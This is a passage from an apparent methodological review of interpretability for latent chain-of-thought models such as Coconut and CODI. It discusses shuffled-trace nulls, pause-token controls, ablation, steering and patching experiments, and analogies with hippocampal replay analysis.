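However, the borrowed traces match the gold ones only in their number of steps, and the check on the final result makes the borrowed traces much harder to find. When the model's answer is correct, a gold trace passes this check automatically. Terry's trace passes it on Carmen's problem only if 75 is among the lens's top ten candidates for her answer. Many borrowed traces presumably fail this check before the search looks at any latent thoughts. The 2% to 8% therefore doesn't measure how often the latent thoughts would contain another problem's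 intermediate steps by chance. A fairer null would borrow traces from problems whose answer is also 70, or drop the final check for both kinds of trace.

The same check complicates the comparison between right and wrong answers. When the models answered incorrectly, the search found a gold trace in only 24% to 36% of cases. The correct answer was in the top ten for only 47% to 56% of those problems, so the search automatically failed on the rest. Part of the drop therefore comes from the design of the search rather than from missing steps in the latent thoughts.

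These problems probably don't account for the whole difference between gold and borrowed traces, so the experiment still counts against the worry that the lens shows every number everywhere. Other rivals survive even a perfect version of this shuffle. A text-only predictor would beat the shuffled pairings easily, and so would a verbalizer that did its own arithmetic. The shuffle also can't show that the model's answer depends on the decoded steps, or that a model without latent thoughts would lack them. (Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for traces only in arithmetic because stopping the latent thoughts early had almost no effect on the models' answers to logic problems.)

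### Checking steps with altered prompts

The altered prompts that Dilgren and Wiegreffe used to verify steps are part of a method called forward chaining, which doesn't need a gold trace. It works as follows:

1. At each latent thought, take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a possible step.
2. List the calculations that could give this result, using numbers from the question, earlier results and the lens's top tokens at an earlier latent thought.
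3. Test a candidate calculation with three altered prompts, each of which changes one number. If the lens's number doesn't change as predicted often enough, try the next candidate.
4. Start from the model's answer and work backwards, joining the steps into a trace.

This produced a fully verified trace for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut model's correct answers when each step had to pass one of the three checks, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three.

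One of their examples shows why a single check is weak evidence. In this word problem, Ali has won 22 medals, his friend Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The lens showed 17 at one latent thought of a CODI model. The obvious calculation is 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 also gives 17. Changing 22 to 23 should produce 18 under either calculation, and it did. The other two checks ruled out the wrong one. When 5 became 6, the lens showed 16, which matches 22 − 6, while 6 + 22 − 10 gives 18. When 10 became 20, the lens still showed 17, which matches 22 − 5, while 5 + 22 − 20 gives 7.

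Suppose a wrong calculation has probability *q* of passing any one check, and the checks are independent. It then passes at least one of three checks with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)³, and all three with probability *q*³. If *q* were 0.3, these would be about 66% and 3%. The method also tries further candidates after a failure, which raises both figures. Nobody knows *q*, so it is hard to say how much of the 93% is luck. A researcher could measure this by keeping the altered prompts, shuffling the lens's outputs among altered prompts for similar problems, and repeating the whole search, including the attempts with further candidates.

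The strictest rule isn't necessarily the best, because a correct description of a model's original reasoning can fail the check if the model makes a mistake on the altered prompt. In Ali's problem, changing 5 to 6 should have changed the answer to 380, but the model answered 400. A researcher could use a shuffled comparison to choose the rule with the largest margin over the null, provided they chose it on separate problems.

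Even the strictest rule doesn't exclude a text-only predictor, which could pass every check by solving each altered problem.

### How different shuffles gave different verdicts on replay

Neuroscientists face a very similar problem when they study hippocampal replay. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat rests after running along a track, these cells sometimes fire again in the same order as during the run. A decoder turns this activity into a probability for each position on the track at each moment, and researchers check whether the positions form a path. As with latent reasoning, there is no independent record of what the rat's brain was replaying, so the evidence depends heavily on shuffles.

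Some researchers had reported that grid cells, which lie in a neighbouring region and fire at many regularly spaced places, replay the same path as place cells at the same time. In *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay between Place Cells and Grid Cells*, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017) tested the method on data where coordinated replay was impossible. They recorded place cells in five rats and grid cells in five other rats, paired the recordings at random, and ran the analysis 1,000 times. A valid test should rarely find coordination in these data.

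One score measured how well the grid cells' decoded positions fitted the place cells' path. The other measured how well each grid cell's spikes, when lined up with that path, matched the cell's usual map of the track. The table gives the share of runs with a significant result.

| Shuffle | Fit to the path | Match with the cell's map |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the grid cells with other place-cell events | 56.9% | Not used |
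| Shift the grid cells' maps along the track | 60.5% | 33.5% |
| Shift the timing of the grid cells' spikes | 0% | 73.6% |

The timing shuffle gave no false positives with one score and the most with the other. A researcher therefore has to test a shuffle with the actual score, on data where the claim is false, rather than rely on the shuffle's reputation. Stricter criteria for replay and a minimum number of spikes greatly reduced the false positives.

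Part of the problem was that the cells shared simple firing patterns. The place cells tended to fire near the ends of the track, and 21% of the pairs of place and grid cells had significantly correlated maps even though the two cells came from different rats. Shifting the maps destroyed this similarity, so the real data stood out from the shifted data. Latent thoughts probably share simple patterns too, such as a formatting marker at the same position in every problem.

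The pairing shuffle's failure is more surprising, since the original pairs were also random. This may be because Trimper and colleagues had matched the original pairs by duration, but had to stretch or shorten the place cells' paths to fit the shuffled pairs. Someone who cut borrowed traces down to the length of Carmen's could make the same mistake. The researcher has to process the real and shuffled items in the same way.

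*Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz et al., 2024) describes a way to check the results of different shuffles. Rats ran on two tracks, and the researchers used the order of the decoded positions to detect replay of one track or the other. They then checked, ignoring the order, whether the same cells' overall activity also favoured that track. If many of the detected events were false, the two methods would often disagree. To estimate the false-positive rate, the researchers randomly reassigned the cells' identities and ran the detection again.

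When each event had to beat two shuffles at a 5% threshold, Takigawa and colleagues estimated a false-positive rate of 7.5% for events while the rats were on the tracks and 8.7% for events during rest afterwards. They also compared four shuffles separately. When they adjusted the thresholds so that every shuffle had a 5% false-positive rate, shuffling the moments in time after decoding detected the fewest events, and those events were the worst at distinguishing the tracks. Before the adjustment, this shuffle had seemed to detect the most events.

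With false positives held at 5%, a test that required events to beat two shuffles detected 35% of them, while a test that used one shuffle detected 32%. The one-shuffle test needed a much stricter threshold to reach that false positive rate. Before the false positive rates were matched, adding the second shuffle had seemed to make detection less sensitive, because it reduced the share of detected events from about 50% to 40%.

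The researchers also measured how treating related data as independent affects a test. Place cells often fire several spikes in a quick burst. Testing the order of firing with one spike per cell gave a false positive rate of about 5%, but using every spike raised it to about 17%. Counting ten wordings of Carmen's problem as ten separate problems could similarly inflate the evidence.

Takigawa and colleagues found that a detection method looks better than it is if researchers measure its false positives with the same kind of randomization the method already uses. A researcher who tests decoded reasoning by swapping traces should therefore estimate false positives another way, such as by running the entire test on a network with random weights.

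### Null data that keep the simpler patterns

Shuffling often destroys more than the researcher intended. Shuffling the order of a model's latent thoughts, for example, removes both the order of the reasoning and any smooth change from one vector to the next. A readout could beat this null just because neighbouring vectors are similar.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a test for this problem in recordings of large groups of neurons. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the test to people with paralysis and explains that a complex enough recording can contain almost any pattern by chance. The test therefore generates artificial data with the same averages and correlations as the real recording, and a pattern counts as new only if it is stronger in the real data.

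The recording is a three-way table *Z*, with an entry for each time *t*, neuron *k* and experimental condition *c*. After subtracting the averages, the researcher calculates how similar the activity is at any two times *i* and *j*:

Σᵀᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σ_c *Z*ᵢₖ_c *Z*ⱼₖ_c

There are corresponding formulas for pairs of neurons and pairs of conditions. The method then draws artificial recordings from the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution that has these averages and similarities. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used three types of artificial data. The first kept only the similarities between times, the second also kept those between neurons, and the third also kept those between conditions. A researcher can compare the three to see which of these simpler patterns is enough to produce the result.

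For a latent reasoning model, the latent thoughts would correspond to the times, the entries in each vector to the neurons, and the problems to the conditions. The method suits claims about the shape of the model's reasoning, such as that its latent thoughts move in a loop as it works through a problem. It is less useful for the numbers in Carmen's trace, because artificial vectors would rarely make the lens show 30 and 40 in the right places, and almost any readout of those numbers would do better than they would.

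Failing this test can also be uninformative when the data are limited. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports that rotating patterns in neural activity passed the test at first, but were no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had measurements of muscles or movement. A model with only six latent thoughts may provide too little data to distinguish a real pattern from a smooth drift.

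## Comparison models that lack the claimed mechanism

Shuffled traces can show that decoded steps belong to a particular problem, but not that a particular training method produced them. Comparing against a network with random weights doesn't help much either. Such a network can't do arithmetic with or without a feedback loop, so Coconut would outperform it even if the loop did nothing. A better comparison is a matched control model, which gets the same training as the model under study but lacks the claimed mechanism.

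### Building a matched control

Coconut differs from a GPT-2 that answers directly in at least four ways. It feeds activations back into itself, has extra positions between the question and the answer where it can compute, is trained on written solutions, and follows a curriculum that removes those solutions one step at a time. Any of these could explain why 30 and 40 are readable in its activations, so a control for the feedback loop has to match Coconut in everything except the loop.

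One way to do this is with pause tokens, which are learned vectors that fill the latent positions. If *h*ₜ is the final-layer activation at latent position *t*, the next input is

Coconut: *h*ₜ
Pause control: *p*ₜ₊₁

where *p*ₜ₊₁ is the same for every question. The control can still work on Carmen's question at these positions, because each layer draws on activations at earlier positions. What it loses is depth. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and six latent thoughts let Coconut send a calculation through all 12 seven times in a row before it starts its answer. The control gets one pass.

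The researcher trains both models on the same data for the same number of updates and applies the same readout to both. Ideally, they also train each model several times, because two versions of one method can differ considerably in accuracy. Aswal and colleagues and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both trained CODI on Llama 3.2 1B with the same arithmetic dataset, and their models solved 44.6% and 56.0% of the test problems, respectively, though the groups used different settings, such as the learning rate. Aswal and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling test problems, which doesn't capture variation between trained models.

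### Two claims about latent thoughts

Hao and colleagues argued that Coconut performs something like a breadth-first search on ProsQA, their set of puzzles about invented categories. A puzzle might state that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, along with many irrelevant facts, then ask which of two categories Tom belongs to. The facts form a graph, and a breadth-first search checks every category one link from Tom, then every category two links away, instead of following a single path to its end.

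To look for this, they switched the model back to words after *k* latent thoughts and calculated how likely it was to name each category next:

*p*(category) = ∏ᵢ *p*(tokenᵢ | question, latent thoughts, "Every", earlier tokens of the name)

The probability was first spread over several candidates, then concentrated on those that led to the answer. Hao and colleagues interpreted the spread as superposition, where one vector holds several possible paths at once, and the narrowing as the search progressing. Later theoretical work, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe discuss, explains how a Coconut model could carry out such a search.

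Shen and colleagues, who introduced CODI, made the other claim. They found that the logit lens often shows intermediate results at CODI's latent thoughts, and proposed that the model uses these vectors as a scratchpad for arithmetic.

Aswal and colleagues tested both claims on these models, training each one separately for the graph puzzles and for arithmetic:

| Model | How it differs from Coconut |
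|---|---|
| Pause control | Learned tokens replace the feedback loop |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 30% of training updates come from some other stage of the curriculum |
| CODI | It has a feedback loop but learns by self-distillation |
| Written-reasoning model | It learns to write out its steps |
| Plain model | It has no training on the task |

The written-reasoning and plain models don't normally have latent positions, so the researchers forced some on them.

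### The search pattern without the feedback loop

On the graph puzzles, the pause control reproduced Coconut's pattern almost exactly. Aswal and colleagues measured the spread over candidates by entropy, scaled so that 1 is an even spread and 0 means that one candidate has all the probability. Over four latent thoughts, the entropy fell from 0.43 to 0.14 in Coconut and from 0.51 to 0.13 in the control. The top candidate was a correct one for 64% of Coconut's puzzles at the start and 93% after four thoughts, compared with 65% and 97% for the control. (Only 182 of the 500 test puzzles had at least two candidates at that depth.)

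The mixed-curriculum Coconut kept its feedback loop but showed the reverse pattern. It gave nearly all the probability to categories one link away at first, and less to the candidates at greater depths. The pattern therefore appeared without the loop and changed when only the curriculum changed, which suggests it comes from the curriculum. With Llama 3.2 1B, the pause control again matched Coconut, but the mixed curriculum had a milder effect, with confidence peaking partway through.

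The model probably settled on its answer early, which would explain the narrowing more simply than a breadth-first search. After one latent thought, such a search should favour the categories one link from Tom, yet Coconut's total probability for all of them was 0.00 to two decimal places. If the model had already settled on "zhorpus", it would give high probability to the candidates only once the researchers looked deep enough in the graph to include that answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the category with the most probability early on was the model's final answer. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, also found that the final answer dominated from the start in a fine-tuned Coconut. In a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next category dominated first and the answer dominated only at the end.

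The plain GPT-2 results show how much the choice of measure matters. The model assigned the candidates a total probability of only 0.07 before any latent thoughts and 0.01 after one. But before any latent thoughts, its top-ranked candidate was correct for 81% of the puzzles, more often than Coconut's. The ranking alone would have suggested search in a model that solves only 2.4% of the puzzles.

### The scratchpad in the control models

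For arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues counted how often the tokens decoded at a latent position included a result from the gold trace. The table gives each model's accuracy and its match rate over all seven positions.

| Model | GPT-2: match rate | GPT-2: accuracy | Llama: match rate | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| Written-reasoning model | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
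| Pause control | 62.1% | 26.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% | 9.0% | 51.7% |
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% | 30.2% | 44.6% |

Match rates don't follow accuracy. Among the trained GPT-2 models, the pause control has the most readable steps and the lowest accuracy. The mixed-curriculum Llama is one of the most accurate models and has the least readable steps. The plain Llama matches CODI's rate with no training on the task, although the plain GPT-2 hardly ever produces a match. A null model can be much harder to beat with a newer network than with a small, old one.

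However, averaging over positions understates CODI's advantage over the controls. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, 70% to 75% of problems had a match at alternate positions, and almost none had one at the positions in between. The pause control stayed between 59% and 66% at every position, so CODI beat it by 9 to 12 percentage points at the positions where CODI had matches. The Llama version of CODI had a match at its first position for 72% of problems, compared with 34% for the plain Llama.

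The alternation also appeared in Coconut and the written-reasoning model, so CODI's self-distillation isn't necessary for it. The pause control didn't alternate, which leaves open whether the feedback loop contributes. But that control was designed to match Coconut, and it differs from CODI in its curriculum and training objective as well as the loop. A fair test of CODI's loop would need a version of CODI with pause tokens, which the study didn't include. In the Llama version of CODI, the strict alternation disappeared.

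Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the steps appeared in order, by checking whether each latent thought matched the step at the same position. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, the match fell from 64% at the first position to 15% at the third and 0.2% at the seventh. They took this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad, but the measure is too strict for a model that uses two positions per step. Such a model would show the second result at the third position, which the test would count as a mismatch. Few problems have seven steps, too. Cywiński and colleagues, whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe, found that CODI stored the first two results of three-step problems at its third and fifth latent thoughts, which looks fairly orderly.

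### Removing the latent thoughts

Aswal and colleagues removed the latent thoughts from Coconut, CODI and the controls. The table gives the accuracy of their GPT-2 models with and without latent thoughts.

| Model | Graph puzzles: with | Without | Arithmetic: with | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
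| Mixed-curriculum Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI lost essentially nothing on the graph puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues similarly found that a fine-tuned Coconut scored 99.0% with its latent thoughts and 96.6% without them.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the reasoning early by inserting the closing marker after zero to five latent thoughts instead of the usual six. They recorded the point after which the model's answer no longer changed. On ProsQA, Coconut needed none of its latent thoughts and CODI needed at most 4%, on average. Models that wrote out their steps needed 75% to 98% of them. On arithmetic, the GPT-2 version of Coconut needed 69% of its latent thoughts and the Llama version only 23%.

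Early stopping shows that latent thoughts are unnecessary, but it doesn't show that they are inactive. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that a model might still search while it reads the question, or when its latent thoughts are available. However, a search that doesn't change the answer can't explain why Coconut does well on these puzzles.

The large drops on arithmetic are harder to interpret, because removing the latent thoughts also removes positions that the model was trained with. The pause control has no feedback loop, yet when Aswal and colleagues removed its pause tokens, its score with Llama fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, about as much as Coconut's fell (from 33.2% to 12.1%). A drop therefore shows only that the model depends on having something at those positions.

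The mixed-curriculum GPT-2 was more accurate at arithmetic without its latent thoughts, possibly because its training kept returning to the stage with full written solutions. Without latent thoughts, it may write out its steps instead.

Replacing the latent thoughts, unlike removing them, keeps the number of positions the same. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each one with the average vector at that position, which removes whatever is particular to the problem. The GPT-2 version of Coconut lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on arithmetic and none on ProsQA. The arithmetic loss is better evidence than removal provides that the model's latent thoughts hold something specific to each arithmetic problem.

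Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to use Coconut's method, then swapped latent thoughts between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. No model's accuracy fell by more than 3.4 points. When they swapped written reasoning instead, accuracy fell by 19 to 50 points. They concluded that the latent thoughts are little more than placeholders.

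That conclusion is too broad, because the models learned latent reasoning from PrOntoQA, another set of logic puzzles on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the latent thoughts unnecessary. Many exam questions also test knowledge more than calculation, and written reasoning often states an answer, so swapping it can directly mislead the model. The latent thoughts did have some influence, since 8% to 23% of answers changed when they came from another question.

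In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) found a similar result in a chess model with 14 billion parameters. Replacing its latent thoughts with one fixed vector didn't significantly change how often it made legal moves. Kshirsagar argues that most of the benefit of latent reasoning in this model came from how training changed its weights.

### Giving every method the same training

A model trained to answer directly normally learns only from questions and answers, while Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions. If Coconut wins, the solutions may deserve the credit. The results in Hao and colleagues' original paper already pointed this way:

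| Version of Coconut | Graph puzzles | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Pause tokens instead of latent thoughts | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Same curriculum, no latent thoughts | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Latent thoughts, no gradual curriculum | 76.1% | 14.4% |

On the graph puzzles, the feedback loop added only 0.4 points over pause tokens, while the curriculum added about 21. On arithmetic, the loop added 10 points, so it seems to help there.

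Dilgren and Wiegreffe equalized the training more directly, with a method from Cywiński and colleagues. They trained single models that could answer directly, write out their steps or use latent thoughts, with a marker after the question to select the mode. The loss for the Coconut version was

L = αL_latent + βL_written + γL_direct

with all three weights set to 1. The CODI version also included its usual distillation term. Because the three modes share the same weights and have learned from the same data, any difference between them should come from how the model produces its answer.

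| Model | Graph: direct | Graph: written | Graph: latent | Arithmetic: direct | Arithmetic: written | Arithmetic: latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2% | 88.2% | 94.2% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 29.2% | 59.4% | 30.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8% | 72.6% | 80.0% | 27.8% | 37.2% | 33.7% |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 36.1% | 53.6% | 33.7% |

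When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the GPT-2 models separately, Coconut scored 98.0% on the ProsQA graph puzzles and direct answering scored 76.0%. With shared training, the 22-point lead disappeared. This is strong evidence that the lead came from training.

The arithmetic results are less conclusive. Direct answers were about as accurate as latent reasoning in three of the four models, but the shared training seems to have made latent reasoning less accurate. The GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 33.1% when trained only for latent reasoning and 22.1% with the shared training, and the Llama version of CODI fell from 56.0% to 33.7%. A model trained only for latent reasoning may therefore make more use of its latent thoughts than these models do. Cywiński and colleagues trained their own Llama CODI model and found a 4.9-point advantage for latent reasoning over direct answers, where Dilgren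 and Wiegreffe found a 2.4-point disadvantage.

If the feedback loop helps by providing extra computation, we might expect a longer loop to help more. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's arithmetic accuracy stayed between 31% and 33% when it was trained with anywhere from 6 to 21 latent thoughts. Six may already be enough for most school problems, but there is no sign that Coconut benefited from more than six.

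### Models that do seem to need their latent thoughts

The evidence for a search is much better when a small model learns latent reasoning from scratch. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models of different depths on a simplified version of ProsQA:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
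| Without latent thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

The two-layer model depended heavily on its latent thoughts. At intermediate steps, it gave the most probability to the correct next category but kept a substantial share for other neighbours, as a breadth-first search would. Deeper models tended to learn shortcuts instead. The two-layer model probably has to use the loop because two layers are too few to follow a long chain of links in one pass.

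These steps were readable partly because the researchers trained the model to predict the first category on the path after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on. The probability the model assigned to wrong neighbours is more interesting because the researchers didn't train for it directly, though a model that was merely unsure of the next step would show it too. A pause control for the two-layer model would be useful.

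Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think that ordinary language training also discourages superposition, because it teaches models to commit to one token in their last layers. They gave Qwen2-1.5B, an ordinary language model, evenly weighted mixtures of several tokens as input. The spread in its predictions collapsed in the final layers, but not in a copy with random weights.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found evidence of real intermediate steps in CODI. Their task has one correct sequence of steps. Starting from *s*₁ = *x*₁, the model must calculate

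*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁*x*ₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. With three inputs, the only intermediate result is *s*₂. The logit lens gave it an average probability of 0.36 to 0.71 across the latent thoughts. When Liang and Pan prevented the answer position from drawing on the latent thoughts and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The last input, *x*₃, reached the answer by a separate, direct route.

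This supports the claims that *s*₂ is readable and that the answer depends on it, but not the claim that the feedback loop calculated it. A probe could already find *s*₂ at the opening marker, before the model had fed anything back. The latent thoughts may mainly carry a result that an ordinary forward pass had produced.

With five or more inputs, only the last one or two intermediate results remained readable. The results also depended on the modulus. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 turns both 7 and 12 into 20, so the rest of the calculation is the same for either starting number. When the modulus was prime, multiplying by anything except zero lost no information, and both accuracy and the number of readable steps declined. Liang and Pan conclude that CODI performs better when it can discard part of the history. A readout that works on short problems may therefore be weak evidence of how the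 same model handles long ones.

### What a shared pattern proves

If a pause control shows the same pattern as Coconut, the pattern is not evidence that the feedback loop is special, though it may still be evidence of reasoning. Carmen's two products, 10 × 3 and 5 × 8, don't depend on each other, so a network could calculate both in one pass and add them in a later layer. The 30 and 40 could therefore be real steps in the calculation in both the pause control and Coconut. The results of Aswal and colleagues count much more against the claim that the loop produced the steps than against the claim that the trained model computed them.

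Two models that show the same pattern may still work differently. Both Coconut and the GPT-2 pause control had readable intermediate results on arithmetic, but Coconut lost 28 points without its latent positions, while the pause control lost 5.

Even when the patterns differ, the mechanism may not be the cause. Coconut solves more arithmetic problems than its pause control, and a more accurate model may represent more correct steps however it computes them. Comparing the models only on problems that both answer correctly would remove much of this bias.

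A better test of the loop would use problems that have the same number of steps but differ in how those steps depend on each other. Terry's problem is a chain in which each step needs the previous result, while two of Carmen's three steps can be done at once. If the loop matters because it allows longer calculations, Coconut's lead over the pause control should be larger on chains like Terry's. Aswal and colleagues have released their trained models, so other researchers could run this test without training new ones.

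## Baselines for intervention experiments

A pause control can help show where Carmen's 30 came from, but not whether the model used it to reach 70. To test this, researchers change the 30 inside the network and see what happens to the answer. If the model adds the decoded 30 to 40, replacing the 30 with 50 should turn 70 into 90.

These experiments need baselines as much as probes do, because almost any large disturbance inside a network will change some of its answers.

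### Removing, steering and patching

Let *h* be an activation and *v* a unit vector whose direction supposedly carries the decoded content. Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | New activation | Expected result if the model uses *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* | The model loses the content and makes more errors |
| Steering | *h* + α*v* | The answer shifts towards what *v* represents as α grows |
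| Patching | *h* + (*v*·*h*′ − *v*·*h*)*v* | The answer changes to fit the content of *h*′ |

In the last row, *h*′ is the activation from another problem, called the donor. Researchers can also replace the whole activation with zeros or an average, which is called ablation, or with *h*′, which is called patching.

Ablation gives the least specific evidence, since a changed answer doesn't show what the model lost. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one latent thought at a time with zeros in several versions of Coconut and CODI. In several of the models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to arithmetic problems, but mostly fewer than 10% of the answers to common-sense questions. Some latent thoughts mattered much more than others, and changing an early one often affected a much later one more than the next one. However, a vector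 of zeros is unlike anything these models normally feed back to themselves, so some answers may have changed just because the input was strange.

Patching makes a more precise prediction. Few explanations other than addition would lead someone to expect exactly 90 from Carmen's model.

### Turning Carmen's 70 into 90

The donor problem should have an intermediate result of 50 and a final answer other than 90. Changing Carmen's problem from 3 crosswords to 5 gives the right intermediate result, but the final answer is then 90. If the donor's latent thought already contained that answer, the patched model could output 90 without doing any addition.

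A better donor has 5 crosswords and 3 sudokus, so its steps are 50, 15 and 65. The researcher replaces Carmen's latent thought 1 with the donor's latent thought that shows 50, then lets the model calculate the later thoughts as usual. An answer of 90 means the model combined the new 50 with Carmen's 40. An answer of 65 suggests it copied the donor's answer, and 70 means the patch had no visible effect.

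The same experiment needs several controls.

| Change to Carmen's latent thoughts | Expected answer if the model uses the 30 |
|---|---|
| A donor vector containing 50 replaces latent thought 1 | 90 |
| A donor vector containing 30, from a different problem, replaces latent thought 1 | 70 |
| Latent thought 1 moves the same distance in a random direction | 70, or an error with no pattern |
| The donor vector containing 50 replaces latent thought 2, where the lens shows no arithmetic | 70 |

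The donor with the same value is probably the most useful control. Inserting its vector disturbs the model but keeps the supposedly important number the same. If the model stops answering 70, either something else in the vector matters or inserting a vector from another problem is itself enough to disrupt the model.

The random change has to be as large as the real one, so its length should equal the distance between the donor's vector and Carmen's. Some researchers also require it to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction under test. This makes little difference in a large model, because random directions are already nearly orthogonal. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.04.

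A result of 90 from the last control would still be consistent with the claim that the model uses the intermediate result, but it would suggest that the model also reads the value from latent thought 2, in a form that the lens does not detect.

The researcher also needs to know how often the unpatched model answers 90, since that might be a common mistake on this problem. That rate is one baseline. Another is the match rate after shuffling the predictions, so that Carmen's patched answer is compared with the number predicted for some other problem. The evidence is the margin by which the patched model's match rate exceeds the highest of these baselines. Counting every changed answer as a success would be much too generous, because a patch that merely disrupted the model would score well.

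### Patching the intermediate results of CODI

In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The first two results appeared at the third and fifth latent thoughts.

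One experiment replaced one latent thought at a time with an average over other prompts. When those prompts had the same intermediate values, accuracy stayed the same. When the values were different, accuracy fell noticeably, but only at the third and fifth latent thoughts. At the other positions, neither kind of average reduced accuracy, and at the last two, even random vectors didn't. The positions that affected accuracy were therefore the ones where the lens had shown the intermediate results.

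A fall in accuracy still doesn't show that the model calculated with the new value. Cywiński and colleagues therefore replaced the fifth latent thought with an average taken from problems with a different second result, and counted how often the model gave the answer that followed from that result. In the team problem, replacing 16 with 20 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the expected new answers far more often than it did with no patch or with a random vector, including when the average came from other templates. Copying one donor problem's answer can't easily explain this, because each average combined several problems.

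The patched models still didn't often give the expected answer. The unchanged prompt still pointed to the original answer, so we would expect a partial effect if the model uses both sources. The result is good evidence that the fifth latent thought influences the answer through the number it holds, at least for one small model on problems with a fixed structure. It doesn't show that the model always relies on that thought.

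### Steering against orthogonal directions

Chance is a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied whether ordinary language models settle on an answer before writing out their reasoning. They tested five Gemma and Qwen models on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

They averaged the model's activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The resulting direction, *w*, predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. It did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where most of the models improved a lot by writing out their steps.

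They then added α*w* to the activation at every token the model generated, using negative values of α to push the model towards "no". As a control, they added a random vector of the same length, orthogonal to *w*, and drew a new one for each question.

Steering along *w* changed more answers than the random-vector control did for every model and task. But the control also changed many answers, and its rate generally levelled off at about 50%. A model too disrupted to reason would guess, and a guess between two options differs from the original answer half the time. At high strengths, a 50% change rate is therefore evidence only that steering disrupted the model. The gap between *w* and the control was largest for the two biggest models, mainly because the random vectors affected them less.

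The written reasoning is further evidence against a general breakdown. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards the wrong answer, it sometimes invented a premise that supported that answer, such as "Lionel Messi plays basketball". A badly damaged model would be unlikely to invent premises that fit the answer. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

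As the paper acknowledges, the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have pushed directly towards "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier decision. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate this direct effect from an effect on an earlier decision. The controls also used a random sample of questions, while the main test used only questions that the model had answered correctly. If wrong answers are less stable, this difference would have made the controls slightly harder to beat.

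The equivalent test for Carmen has a much lower chance rate, because a disturbed model could output any number and would rarely produce 90 by luck.

### Where the influence of latent thoughts lies

Aswal and colleagues went beyond removing latent thoughts and used a method called causal tracing. They ran a model on one problem and then on a partner problem with a different answer. Next they ran the partner again, but copied in some of the activations from the original problem, and measured how far this restored the original output:

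IE = 1 − KL_patched / KL_unpatched

IE stands for indirect effect, and each KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities on the original problem and those on the partner, with or without the patch. A score of 1 means the patch completely restored the original output, and 0 means it had no effect.

On the graph puzzles, patching the latent thoughts restored nothing, while patching the prompt positions worked well. The removal experiments could not rule out that a model uses its latent thoughts when it has them and switches to another route when it doesn't. In the patching experiment, the latent thoughts were present and still had no measurable effect.

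On arithmetic, patching single latent thoughts had small effects. Patching all of them together restored more than any other patch in Coconut and CODI, even though the prompt positions still contained the partner problem. The same happened in the later layers of the pause control, so the result isn't specific to the feedback loop. The patch also copied everything in the latent thoughts at once, so it can't establish that intermediate values such as Carmen's 30 caused the restoration. Testing that would require donors that share an intermediate value.

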